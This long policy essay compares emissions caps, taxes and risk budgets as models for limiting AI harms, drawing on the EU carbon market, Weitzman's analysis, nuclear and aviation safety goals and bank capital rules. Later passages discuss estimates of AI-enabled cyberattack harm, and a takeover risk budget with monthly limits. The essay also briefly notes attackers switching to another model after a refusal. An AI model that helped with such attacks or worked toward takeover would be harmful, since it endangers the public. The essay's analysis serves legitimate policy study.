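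The EU's scheme is larger, and emissions from the power stations and factories it covers fell by 51 percent between 2005 and 2024, according to the European Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions under the EU Emissions Trading System*. Silva (2026) reports in *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%* that the total for all covered sectors, including aviation and shipping, fell by 2 percent in 2025 to about 1.16 billion tonnes. Emissions fell by 1.7 percent in electricity and heat, 3.3 percent in industry and 4 percent in shipping, but rose by 0.2 percent in aviation. The target for 2030 is 62 percent below the 2005 level.

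The cap appears to have caused only part of the fall in emissions. Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026), based on a Commission announcement, credits the system with halving emissions in the sectors it covers. The European Environment Agency also credits fuel switching and support for renewable energy. In Germany, industrial emissions under the scheme fell by 5.5 percent in 2025, but the German environment agency attributes this largely to a weak economy. Bayer and Aklin (2020) compared actual emissions with an estimate of what would have happened without the scheme. They found that it avoided about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 percent of the EU's emissions in those years, which is a much smaller effect than the headline reductions suggest.

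The European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026) found that emissions under the cap fell in 2025, while those from cars, buildings, farms and waste stayed broadly stable. These sectors come mostly under national targets, and no EU-wide market was in force for them that year. The Commission will ask nine countries for plans to correct their course, according to EUbusiness' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell 1.6 pct in 2025* (2026). The difference between the two groups suggests that the cap helps, but it explains only part of the difference because cars and farms are also harder to clean up than power stations.

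EUbusiness also notes that emissions under the scheme are below the cap. This means companies have more allowances than they currently need. A large surplus would leave little pressure to cut emissions, so the EU moves surplus allowances into a reserve. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* puts the amount at about 190 million for the year from September 2026. Under the existing rules, the EU cancels whatever the reserve holds above 400 million. According to S&P Global, the Commission proposed in spring 2026 to keep these allowances as a buffer instead of cancelling them, so some could return to the market later.

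Since the cap fixes the quantity, surprises change the price instead. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving*, by the EU's financial markets regulator ESMA, reports that the carbon price fell 29 percent in three months in early 2026, partly because traders disagreed about future rules. Governments can change a cap that companies must obey, and the EU's rules were still unsettled later that year. In July 2026 the Commission proposed a reform for the years after 2030. *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by November a leaked compromise would have softened the proposal with concessions on free allowances and international carbon credits.

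### Pollution budgets for American rivers

Caps have worked much less well where many small sources contribute to the total. The US Clean Water Act of 1972 requires states to identify waters that fail their quality standards and to calculate a "total maximum daily load" for each pollutant. This budget is divided into shares for factories and sewage works, shares for scattered sources such as farms, and a margin of safety. On paper it is a complete ambient standard, because it limits pollution in the whole river and covers every source.

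The law, however, requires permits for factories and sewage works but not for most farmland runoff, which states try to reduce largely through persuasion and subsidies. In *Clean Water Act* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed state officials about a sample of long-established pollution budgets. The officials reported that 83 percent of the budgets had met their targets for sources with permits, but only 20 percent had met their targets for scattered sources. It is hard to tell how much of the phosphorus in a river came from one field, so some economists have suggested taxing all the farms on a river according to the pollution measured downstream.

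Harm from AI can come from both kinds of source. A company that serves a model to millions of people from its own data centres resembles a power station, because there are few such companies and each can keep records. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer is more like a farmer. If a government set a budget for some harm from AI but could enforce only the large companies' share, those companies might stay within their share while the total still exceeded the budget, as has happened with rivers in many states.

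### Limiting the quantity or setting a price

A government can tax pollution instead of capping it. If the government knew exactly what every cut would cost, it could reach the same total either way. In the example with factories A and B, a tax of 60 euros a tonne would lead to the same 80 tonnes of cuts as the cap. The results differ when the government gets the costs wrong. If cuts cost more than expected, companies make fewer of them under a tax and total pollution is higher than planned, while under a cap they make the same cuts and pay more for them.

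Weitzman (1974) worked out which mistake is worse in *Prices vs. Quantities*. The comparison depends on two slopes. Marginal abatement cost is the cost of avoiding one more unit of pollution, and *c* is how fast it rises as companies avoid more. Marginal damage is the harm from one more unit of pollution, and *d* is how fast it rises as pollution grows. If σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal abatement cost, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

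Δ = σ²(*c* − *d*) / 2*c*²

When *d* is larger than *c*, meaning that marginal damage rises more steeply than marginal abatement cost, Δ is negative and the cap is better. The formula assumes that both rise in straight lines and that the error shifts the marginal cost up or down without changing its slope.

Suppose the government underestimates the marginal cost by 6 euros. Had it known the true cost, it would have asked for 6/(*c* + *d*) fewer tonnes of cuts. Companies don't reduce their cuts under the cap, while under the tax they reduce them by 6/*c* tonnes, which is always too large a reduction. The loss from being *g* tonnes away from the best result is ½(*c* + *d*)*g*².

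| | Damage rises steeply (*d* = 3, *c* = 1) | Cost rises steeply (*d* = 1, *c* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best reduction in cuts | 1.5 tonnes | 1.5 tonnes |
| Reduction under the tax | 6 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| Loss under the cap | €4.50 | €4.50 |
| Loss under the tax | €40.50 | €0.50 |

The tax does nine times as badly as the cap in the first case, and the reverse is true in the second. Carbon dioxide is usually closer to the second case. It stays in the atmosphere so long that one year's emissions add little to the stock, so the damage from a tonne hardly depends on that year's total. Many economists therefore prefer a carbon tax. The EU chose a cap partly because EU law requires every member state to agree to a European tax, and an attempt to introduce one failed in the 1990s.

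Some AI harms are like carbon dioxide in this respect. If agents wrongly cost thousands of people five euros each, the ten-thousandth loss is about as bad as the first. Because marginal damage is flat, a charge for each harmful action would probably work better than a cap. A charge wouldn't stop companies from using agents in a year when the agents turned out to be unusually valuable.

Other harms rise steeply. A public office may cope with 1,000 applications a day but collapse at 3,000, and the application that causes the collapse does far more damage than the first. The critical population size in Crawley and Tanaka's theory would be an extreme example. A cap is the better choice for such harms if the regulator knows roughly where the danger begins, because a cap of 4,000 applications wouldn't help this office.

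In Weitzman's result, uncertainty about the damage affects the choice between a cap and a tax only if it is correlated with uncertainty about the cost. If damage and cost tend to be high together, that favours a cap. This could well happen with AI agents. As agents become more capable, companies lose more by limiting them and also give them more access to money and computers, so mistakes do more harm. A tax would let use expand just when the damage was greatest. But nobody has measured either of the slopes in Weitzman's formula for any of these harms, so for now the formula is mainly useful for deciding what to measure.

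### A proposal to cap AI computation

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade scheme for AI. They want to reduce AI's environmental cost and help smaller companies and academics, who can't afford the computing power that the largest firms buy. They estimate that OpenAI, handling 2.5 billion prompts a day, used about 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity daily, which caused around 350 tons of carbon dioxide emissions.

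The scheme would cover companies that perform more than a set number of computing operations. It would count inference (running a finished model to answer users) but not training, because Bornstein and Bedi think limiting training would harm research. A public body would give each company free allowances for the year. Companies could sell or save spare allowances, and those that used more than they held would pay heavy penalties.

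The number of allowances for company *i* would be

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

where *O* is the number of operations the company performs, *B* is a benchmark for the electricity needed per operation, and *C* is an "assistance factor" that the public body can raise or lower, for instance to reward clean energy. If the company actually needs *E* units of electricity per operation, its allowances cover *A*/*E* operations. An efficient company has allowances left to sell, and an inefficient one has to buy some.

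Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would perform fewer operations under this scheme, under a simple model of what companies want. A company that performs *x* operations loses *x*^(−*k*) through imperfect answers, where *k* is a positive constant, and pays *a* for each operation. Its best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If allowances trade at a price of *b* per operation, the choice becomes (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), which is always smaller. With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, for example, operations fall from 10 units to about 7.

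The proof is correct, but its result doesn't depend on the number of allowances. The whole reduction comes from the price *b*, so a tax of the same size would have the same effect. The proof also treats each company's allowances as fixed, whereas in the scheme they grow with the company's own operations. If the allocation followed current use exactly, with *C* set to 1, a company of benchmark efficiency would receive enough new allowances to cover each extra operation. The scheme would then add nothing to the cost of expanding, so it wouldn't change the company's best choice. Bornstein and Bedi mention measuring output with the EU's two-year average, which would delay the extra allowances but not remove them.

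So the proposal works like a rate standard. It rewards companies for using less electricity per operation, which is much of what Bornstein and Bedi want, but it doesn't cap the total. The EU also hands out free allowances according to production and a benchmark, but it sets the overall total first and can reduce the free allowances if they would exceed the share available for them. An AI scheme could do the same. If companies qualified for 150 megawatts of allowances and the cap was 100, each would receive two-thirds of its claim.

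Even with a fixed total, the cap would limit electricity use much better than it would limit harms such as fraud or unfair treatment. Electricity is easy to meter in a large data centre, though the resulting emissions depend on whether it comes from coal or wind. But an AI system can use a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a harmless video clip to write a message that cheats a pensioner out of their savings. A ranking tool also uses about the same amount of electricity whether or not it treats an applicant fairly.

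The mismatch grows as AI systems become more efficient. Bornstein and Bedi note that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. Under a constant cap on emissions, it could therefore answer thirty times as many prompts. If the share of harmful answers stayed the same, their number would also rise thirtyfold.

Computation is an incomplete measure even of environmental harm. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* that people pay too little attention to what companies use AI for. They cite an industry analysis in which AI and other digital tools cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20 percent. If cheaper production leads people to burn more oil, the extra emissions could be far larger than the data centre's, and a cap on inference wouldn't account for them.

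Companies could also move the computation elsewhere. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and propose giving allowances away partly to prevent it. Kunkel and colleagues warn that providers could avoid a carbon price by using data centres in other parts of the world, and they suggest charging for the emissions embodied in imported digital services. Such a charge could work for a large provider with paying customers in Europe, but it would do little about companies that run a freely available model on their own machines and each stay below the threshold, even if there are thousands of them.

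### Five papers per author

A limit on each user can easily be mistaken for a cap on the total, as a recent attempt to control the volume of AI-assisted work shows. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that a flood of submissions would leave the 99 members of the programme committee unable to discuss them properly. The committee therefore ruled that no author may appear on more than five submissions for 2027.

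The public list of submissions contained 1,665 papers on 3 November 2026, just after the deadline. This was more than twice the usual number and slightly above the committee's forecast of 1,200 to 1,600. That is about 17 papers per committee member, and papers normally need several readers.

This could have happened without anyone breaking the rule. If each paper had one author, 333 people could have submitted all 1,665. The rule limits papers per author but not the number of authors, and AI makes it easier for new people to become authors. A limit on how many AI agents each person may run would have the same weakness.

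The limit may still have prevented some submissions, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Other conferences also grew quickly. According to STOC's explanation, submissions rose by 50 percent at one theory conference and 66 percent at another, and tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a large AI conference. ICLR had also introduced a limit of 20 papers per author, but fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had exceeded that number the year before, so it could hardly have reduced the total by much. A second ICLR rule probably had more effect. It allows each author only one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference, and about a fifth of the previous year's submissions were papers of this kind. The rule does not limit the number of new authors.

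By Weitzman's reasoning, reviewing is a good candidate for a true cap, because the damage rises steeply once the committee runs out of time. STOC could limit review to 1,000 papers and assign the places by lottery or divide them among universities. Either method would limit the workload, but might turn away the best paper of the year before anyone had read it.

The committee also made each submission take more work. An author must record a 20-to-30-minute talk explaining the paper, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give it. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk. Preparing the talk takes time even if an AI system wrote the paper in an hour, and anyone who submits five papers needs five videos. The committee treated papers without a video by 16 November as withdrawn, so it may have had fewer than 1,665 to judge.

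## Risk budgets for rare and severe harm

A risk budget is a limit that several sources share on their total expected harm, or on the total probability of a severe event. A conference can count its submissions and a power station can meter its sulphur dioxide, but a government that wants to limit the danger of an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid has to limit an estimate, because it can't count disasters that haven't happened.

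Engineers also use the term "risk budget" for a single system. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) sets a risk budget for one AI system and splits it among the system's data, hardware and models. This could help an operator find the part that causes trouble, but it wouldn't limit the combined risk from all the systems in a country.

### Capability thresholds and risk tolerances

AI companies mostly manage severe risks with capability thresholds, such as those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that these thresholds are proxies for risk and don't express how likely or severe the harm is. A model that can break into company networks does little damage if only ten vetted researchers use it, but could do a great deal if anyone can download it, even though its capability is the same.

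A risk tolerance is an explicit limit on acceptable risk. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and that it should represent the total risk society accepts from AI. They want each developer to publish its own tolerance until regulators set one.

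But a firm's own tolerance isn't a share of a society-wide risk budget. If five developers each adopt the 10 percent limit and reach it, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them enables such an attack in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that discussions of risk management often focus on one company's procedures, while society accepts the risk from all the companies together.

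Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the difference from a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed, because the baseline rises too. If each new model carries 5 percent more risk than the last, each increase looks small, but the risk doubles within 15 releases.

### Estimating expected harm

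To share out a budget, a regulator needs a common unit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm, the average over all the ways a year could turn out. For each pathway, or way of causing harm, they calculate

*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. They estimate this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences for all the pathways.

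One of their pathways is ransomware against large companies. They assume that without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success costs 4 million dollars, for a total of 100 billion. They then consider a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which newer models have since overtaken. Such a model would add 5,000 attempts a year, 60 percent of which would succeed, costing another 12 billion dollars. Across ransomware and nine other pathways, from stolen passwords to attacks on national infrastructure, the model would add 67.9 billion dollars of harm a year.

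That figure assumes the company sells access to the general public. For other kinds of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor *s*, which is 1 for public access. They set it at 2 for open weights, which anyone can download, because users can copy the model and strip out its safeguards. If only vetted customers have access, the factor depends on the attacker. It is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who rarely get through an identity check, and 0.09 for the most capable states, which can use front companies.

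| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues apply this to one model at a time. A budget for the sector requires a second sum, over all the models in use:

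*Total* = Σ (over models) Σ (over pathways) *s* × *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* now counts only the attempts that each model adds.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of their numbers are illustrative. Their starting point, 500 billion dollars a year of cybercrime damage worldwide, comes from another study whose estimates range from 100 billion to 1 trillion. They chose the figures for each pathway to add up to that total, and they guessed the exposure factors. The 60 percent success rate comes from a test in which the model took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs. They get 8.4 percent when they multiply estimates for the separate stages of such an attack. Using that rate instead would cut the added harm from the two pathways that target large companies from 18 billion dollars to about 2.5 billion. They also leave out how AI helps defenders.

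They strongly defend only one result, that public access to such a model adds more than 1 billion dollars of harm a year. This holds even if cybercrime costs the world only 100 billion dollars, but the check varies only that starting figure. If the model added a hundredth as many attempts as they assume, the estimated harm would drop to about 0.7 billion dollars a year.

Their calculation also casts some doubt on capability tests as a measure of risk. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common crime. By their estimate, a model that never took over the simulated network would still add about $49.9 billion while staying below the threshold they propose for that test.

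For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not find a defensible figure. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. If an attacker must complete every stage, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so extensive help with planning may matter little if the laboratory work remains very hard. An attacker can also complete some stages in several ways, which makes those stages easier than a single estimate suggests. Nobody has published validated estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, and no existing test is at once demanding enough, widely validated and able to cover the whole attack.

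Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no records to check an estimate against. Insurance claims may eventually reveal that someone overestimated ransomware losses, but a wrong estimate for a biological attack could go uncorrected indefinitely.

### Five developers who each pass

Two American state laws define catastrophic harm with numerical thresholds, but these are not risk budgets. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to reduce the risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in damage. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand attacks that each caused 5 million dollars in damage would total 5 billion dollars without any of them reaching the damage threshold. SB 53 also penalises a developer for breaking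 its own safety framework, but it sets no limit that developers share.

Suppose a government turned the 1 billion dollars into an annual budget for the harm that all advanced models add. Five developers each estimate their contribution at 300 million dollars. If each compares its estimate with the full budget, all five pass, but their estimates add up to 1.5 billion dollars, which exceeds the budget by half.

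The estimates in the table above give much the same result. A model that only vetted customers can use adds $320 million in harm a year, well under $1 billion. Five such models would add $1.6 billion if their harms summed.

Company thresholds don't add up risk across companies, even though the companies recognise that they depend on one another's safeguards. Google DeepMind, for example, acknowledges in its framework that its measures will protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection.

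A shared budget would require much stricter safeguards. A developer that could use the whole $1 billion would have to limit criminals to about 1.5 percent of the effective access they get from a public service. With an equal share of $200 million, it would have to limit them to 0.3 percent.

### Dividing the budget

Dividing the budget equally among developers is simplest, but a sixth developer would cut each share from $200 million to $167 million. A company might also split itself in two to claim a second share. And a developer with a thousand customers would be allowed as much harm as one with a billion.

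The regulator could instead divide the budget in proportion to use, so that a company with half of all use gets 500 million dollars. This treats users more evenly but rewards companies that are already large. As with free pollution allowances, the regulator would have to fix the total first, or the budget would grow with the industry.

An auction would let developers' bids determine how much of the risk budget each receives. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a related proposal by Larsen and colleagues, in which countries cap the production of computing hardware and robots and auction tradable permits. The revenue would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Developers could buy and sell permits for expected harm much as factories trade pollution allowances.

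But expected harm has to be estimated, whereas officials can simply count chips. Once permits have a price, a developer saves money whenever an assessor lowers the estimate, whether or not the model has become safer. An auction also lets the developers who can pay the most impose the most risk on the public, which many people would object to even if it were efficient.

A government could charge developers for risk instead of dividing the budget among them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which the government covers AI disasters too large for private insurers and charges each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks under a system that rewards honest answers. The fees could help pay for safety research. But if each of the five developers thought it worthwhile to pay for 300 million dollars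 of expected harm, the total expected harm would again be 1.5 billion dollars.

Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities favours the fee more than one might expect, because each dollar of expected harm is by definition as bad as the next, so marginal damage is flat. The case for a fixed budget is stronger if a government regards some chance of disaster as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Calculation can't settle how large a chance that is, and Caputo and colleagues call it an important political question that governments currently leave to the companies.

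### Overlapping and correlated risks

Suppose each of five developers has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $30 billion loss, so the expected harm from each is $300 million per year. Their risks could be independent, or the developers could all share a hidden flaw, so that either all five fail or none does.

| | Independent risks | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm per year | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
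| Chance of any loss in a year | 4.9% | 1% |
| Size of the loss if it happens | Usually $30 billion | $150 billion |

In both cases, the total expected harm is the sum of the individual expected harms, but the chance of at least one disaster is not the sum of the individual chances. A budget for expected harm would treat the two cases as equal. A country that could recover from a loss of 30 billion dollars but not from one of 150 billion would need another limit, perhaps on the probability of losing more than 100 billion in a year.

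Developers' estimates of expected harm can be added together only if each harm is counted once. If a gang could carry out the same attack with any of five models, and every developer includes that attack in its estimate, the total counts it five times. Adding up marginal risk, the harm that withdrawing each model alone would prevent, can make the total far too low. The gang would switch to another model if one were withdrawn, so each developer could truthfully report that its model adds very little risk, even though withdrawing all five might prevent a billion dollars of harm.

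Models can also be more dangerous in combination. An attacker might use one company's model to find a weakness and, when it refuses to write the deceptive email, use another company's model to write it. Pathways overlap too, since a stolen password can start a ransomware attack. Anterola and colleagues add up their pathways as if they were separate, and recommend that later work map how one event leads to another.

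A regulator would therefore have to estimate the harm from all the models together, since it couldn't just add up the companies' reports. It would then have to assign parts of that harm to developers by some rule. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for combining even the different risks of one model remain underdeveloped.

### Nuclear and aviation safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used numerical safety goals since 1986. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all the other accidents that Americans generally face. If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, for example, a reactor may add an annual risk of one in 2 million. For people in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.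 Many in the industry had wanted 1 percent instead.

These goals are a policy statement and don't bind plant operators directly, but they influence what the regulator demands. Engineers estimate how often equipment failures would damage a reactor's core, and NRC staff use measures derived from the goals to decide which safety problems deserve attention. Similar analyses help them decide whether to make an existing plant install new equipment. The operator's own duties are much more concrete, and far easier to check than a cancer risk. According to the NRC, the licence requires the operator to keep equipment in working order, follow operating procedures, and carry out regular tests and maintenance. An inspector can check, for example, whether a backup generator starts.

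Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the usual principle in safety regulation is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues calculate that this equals one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Regulators wanted an aircraft's systems to cause at most one serious accident in 10 million flight hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures could cause one, and set the limit for each failure by dividing the total allowed risk equally among them.

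An airline meets this figure mostly through maintenance. Suppose a pump fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and its backup can fail once in a million hours without anyone noticing. If mechanics test the backup every *T* hours, a broken backup goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average. The chance per hour that the pump fails while the backup is broken is about

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶ × *T*/2

To keep this probability below one in a billion, the airline has to test the backup at least every 200 hours, and the mechanic needs to know only that interval.

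International aviation targets are broader. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, asks each country to set an acceptable level of safety performance. Airlines must run a safety management system to look for hazards, set their own safety targets and track whether they meet them. The agency also has an aspirational goal of no deaths on commercial flights from 2030, which is closer to Sweden's road-death target than to the limit on each failure.

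The nuclear goals and the aviation failure limit are useful models for turning a probability into duties, but neither limits a sector's total risk. The nuclear goals protect the people around each plant, so a country could build ten times as many plants, meet the goals at every one, and expect ten times as many accidents. The FAA's limit also allows more accidents when people fly more. Both use averages, which can obscure short periods of higher risk. NRC staff noted that risk can be substantially higher for a short time while a reactor is in an unusual configuration, and an annual AI budget could similarly obscure a few dangerous weeks after a new model is released.

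Campos and colleagues suggest a way to turn a risk tolerance into duties for an AI developer. They pair a sign of danger, such as success in a hacking test, with a required level of protection. For example, a developer with a 200-million-dollar share might have to use identity checks and monitoring to hold criminals' effective access to 0.3 percent once its model can take over the simulated network. An auditor could then try to open accounts under false names and count how many attempts succeed.

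### Ten years without a catastrophe

A regulator can roughly compare a budget for ordinary cybercrime with actual losses, but it can't do this for catastrophes. If the annual risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten years without one is 0.999¹⁰, or 99 percent. If the risk is ten times as high, at 1 in 100, the chance is still 90 percent. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely would, after ten years without a catastrophe, be only 52 percent confident that the lower one was right.

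It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the annual risk was no higher than 1 in 1,000. That calculation also assumes the risk stays constant, but AI developers replace their models every few months. If a catastrophe did occur, the proof that the budget had been exceeded would come only after irreversible harm, which no financial reserve could undo.

Compliance therefore depends on models of what could go wrong, and such models can be badly mistaken. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, criticised risk studies that rated a backup shutdown system at some nuclear plants as highly reliable, although it had proved much less reliable in practice. Nuclear engineers had years of experience with that equipment, while nobody has comparable experience with an AI system more capable than any human expert.

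The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example of a risk budget for an irreversible AI takeover. In it, going at full speed from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of takeover. With regulation, the risk might fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Split among three companies, that risk gives each a limit of roughly 1 percent per month. The AI Futures Project calls this limit "enormously high". As an hourly rate, it is about 14,000 times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure.

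The limit also restricts risk per month rather than total risk. If each of the three companies runs an independent 1 percent risk every month, the combined risk reaches 40 percent after 17 months and 60 percent after 30, with every company still in compliance. A fourth company would raise the 17-month figure to almost 50 percent. To hold the total at 40 percent, the regulator would have to tighten the monthly limit whenever the process took longer or another company joined.

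Slowing AI development may not reduce the total risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the risk of operating a powerful model, which grows with time, from the risk of advancing to a stronger one. Taking twice as long to advance halves the second risk per month but leaves its total unchanged, unless developers use the extra time to make the models safer.

It is unknown whether developers could meet the limit fast enough. In Gan's scenario, which is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the monthly limit without further safety research. A developer that devoted all its computing power to safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17 months to meet the limit. It would have 30 months before a rival could catch up. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive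 as assumed, no policy can meet the limit in that time. Gan notes that nobody has measured that productivity.

The AI Futures Project proposes taking a weighted average of risk estimates for each company from several outside assessors, who would have the same access as employees. Suppose three assessors with equal weight estimate a monthly risk of 0.2, 0.5 and 3 percent. The company would fail with the average of 1.2 percent, but would pass if the rule used the median of 0.5 percent. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a hostile government could abuse judgments that nobody can prove wrong.

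### What a modelled budget can still do

Defenders of risk budgets can reply that governments and companies already accept some level of catastrophic risk, usually without stating it. A written model at least lets critics see which assumptions matter, whereas a company that merely declares its safeguards adequate gives them much less to examine. Because Anterola and colleagues published their figures, anyone can see that their conclusion about access for vetted customers depends on a few guessed exposure factors, and that measuring how often criminals pass identity checks would be more useful than refining the estimate for attacks by states.

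A shared method would also make developers easier to compare. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the simulated network in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI added safeguards because it judged that the model reached its "High" threshold for hacking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. Under the common threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, both models would have triggered extra safeguards.

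Some errors can make a total wrong without changing how developers rank. If the estimate for world cybercrime is double the true figure, correcting it halves every developer's figure and leaves their order the same. But the five developers that together seemed to exceed the budget at 1.5 billion dollars would actually be within it at 750 million. A modelled budget is therefore more reliable for deciding which developer should improve first than for certifying that the sector is safe enough.

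Even the ranking requires everyone to use the same method. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was about 13 times as likely as the other to have an accident, but after some recalculations the difference shrank to a factor of two. If AI developers each built their own risk model, a gap that large could easily come from differences between their models.

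Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. One remedy would be to count the top of each developer's range against the budget. Two developers might both have a best estimate of 150 million dollars, but one has good evidence and a range that ends at 200 million, while the other's range ends at 600 million. Only the first would fit within an equal share of the budget. The second could qualify by making its model safer or by producing better evidence that the model is already safe enough. The EU already asks developers, in its code of practice for general-purpose models, to leave a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, but only for each model separately.

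## Macroprudential regulation as a model for AI

A bank's owners fund part of what it lends, and this capital is a safety margin that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital for its own risks, an approach called microprudential regulation. They have since added macroprudential rules, which aim to keep the whole financial system working. These rules are the most developed example of adjusting each firm's duties to a danger that the firms create together.

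### How sound banks can form an unsound system

Suppose ten banks each own 60 billion euros of loans and 40 billion euros of the same bonds. Each has 6 billion euros of capital and has borrowed the other 94 billion. Supervisors require capital worth at least 5 percent of assets, so all ten pass with 6 percent.

The bonds then lose 5 percent of their value. Each bank loses 2 billion euros, which leaves it with 4 billion of capital and 98 billion of assets, a ratio of 4.1 percent. A bank can get back to 5 percent by selling 18 billion euros of bonds and repaying debt, which reduces its assets to 80 billion. But in this example, every 20 billion euros of sales lowers the price of the bonds by another 1 percent.

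| | One bank sells | All ten sell |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds sold | €18 billion | €180 billion |
| Further fall in the price | 0.9% | 9% |
| Seller's capital ratio before the sale | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Seller's capital ratio after the sale | 4.8% | 2.8% |

In the table, the banks sell before the price falls again, which is a generous assumption. Even so, when all ten sell, each ends up weaker than if none had sold. This kind of sell-off is called a fire sale. A supervisor looking at one bank would have approved its plan, but the 5 percent rule gave all ten a reason to sell at once. Their sales hurt each other because they owned the same bonds, even though they had never lent each other anything.

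The European Systemic Risk Board watches for threats to the EU's financial system. A report by its scientific advisers, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), says that AI could make fire sales more likely. If many institutions rely on a few similar models, they may take similar positions and react to bad news in the same way. If someone discovers a flaw in a popular model, institutions could also all abandon the positions they had taken on its advice.

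### Buffers, surcharges and stress tests

The countercyclical capital buffer makes banks build up extra capital during a lending boom and lets them use it when the boom ends. Basel III, the international bank rules agreed after the 2008 crisis, uses the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide to the buffer's size. This gap is the total debt of households and companies as a percentage of annual GDP, minus its long-run trend. If debt is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 percentage points.

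The guide sets the buffer at zero for a gap of 2 points or less and at 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets for a gap of 10 or more. Between those points it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A credit-to-GDP gap of 6 percentage points gives a countercyclical capital buffer of 1.25 percent of risk-weighted assets. A bank with 400 billion euros of risk-weighted assets would therefore need another 5 billion euros of capital. Risky loans count more heavily than safe ones in this total, which tempts banks to understate the risk.

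Regulators can depart from the guide. Britain's gap has been negative for most of the time since the financial crisis, which would imply no buffer. Yet the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee treats 2 percent as the normal setting when risks are neither high nor low, and kept it there in autumn 2026 (Financial News, *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?*, 2026). The guide is mainly useful as a public reference point, because officials who depart from it have to explain why.

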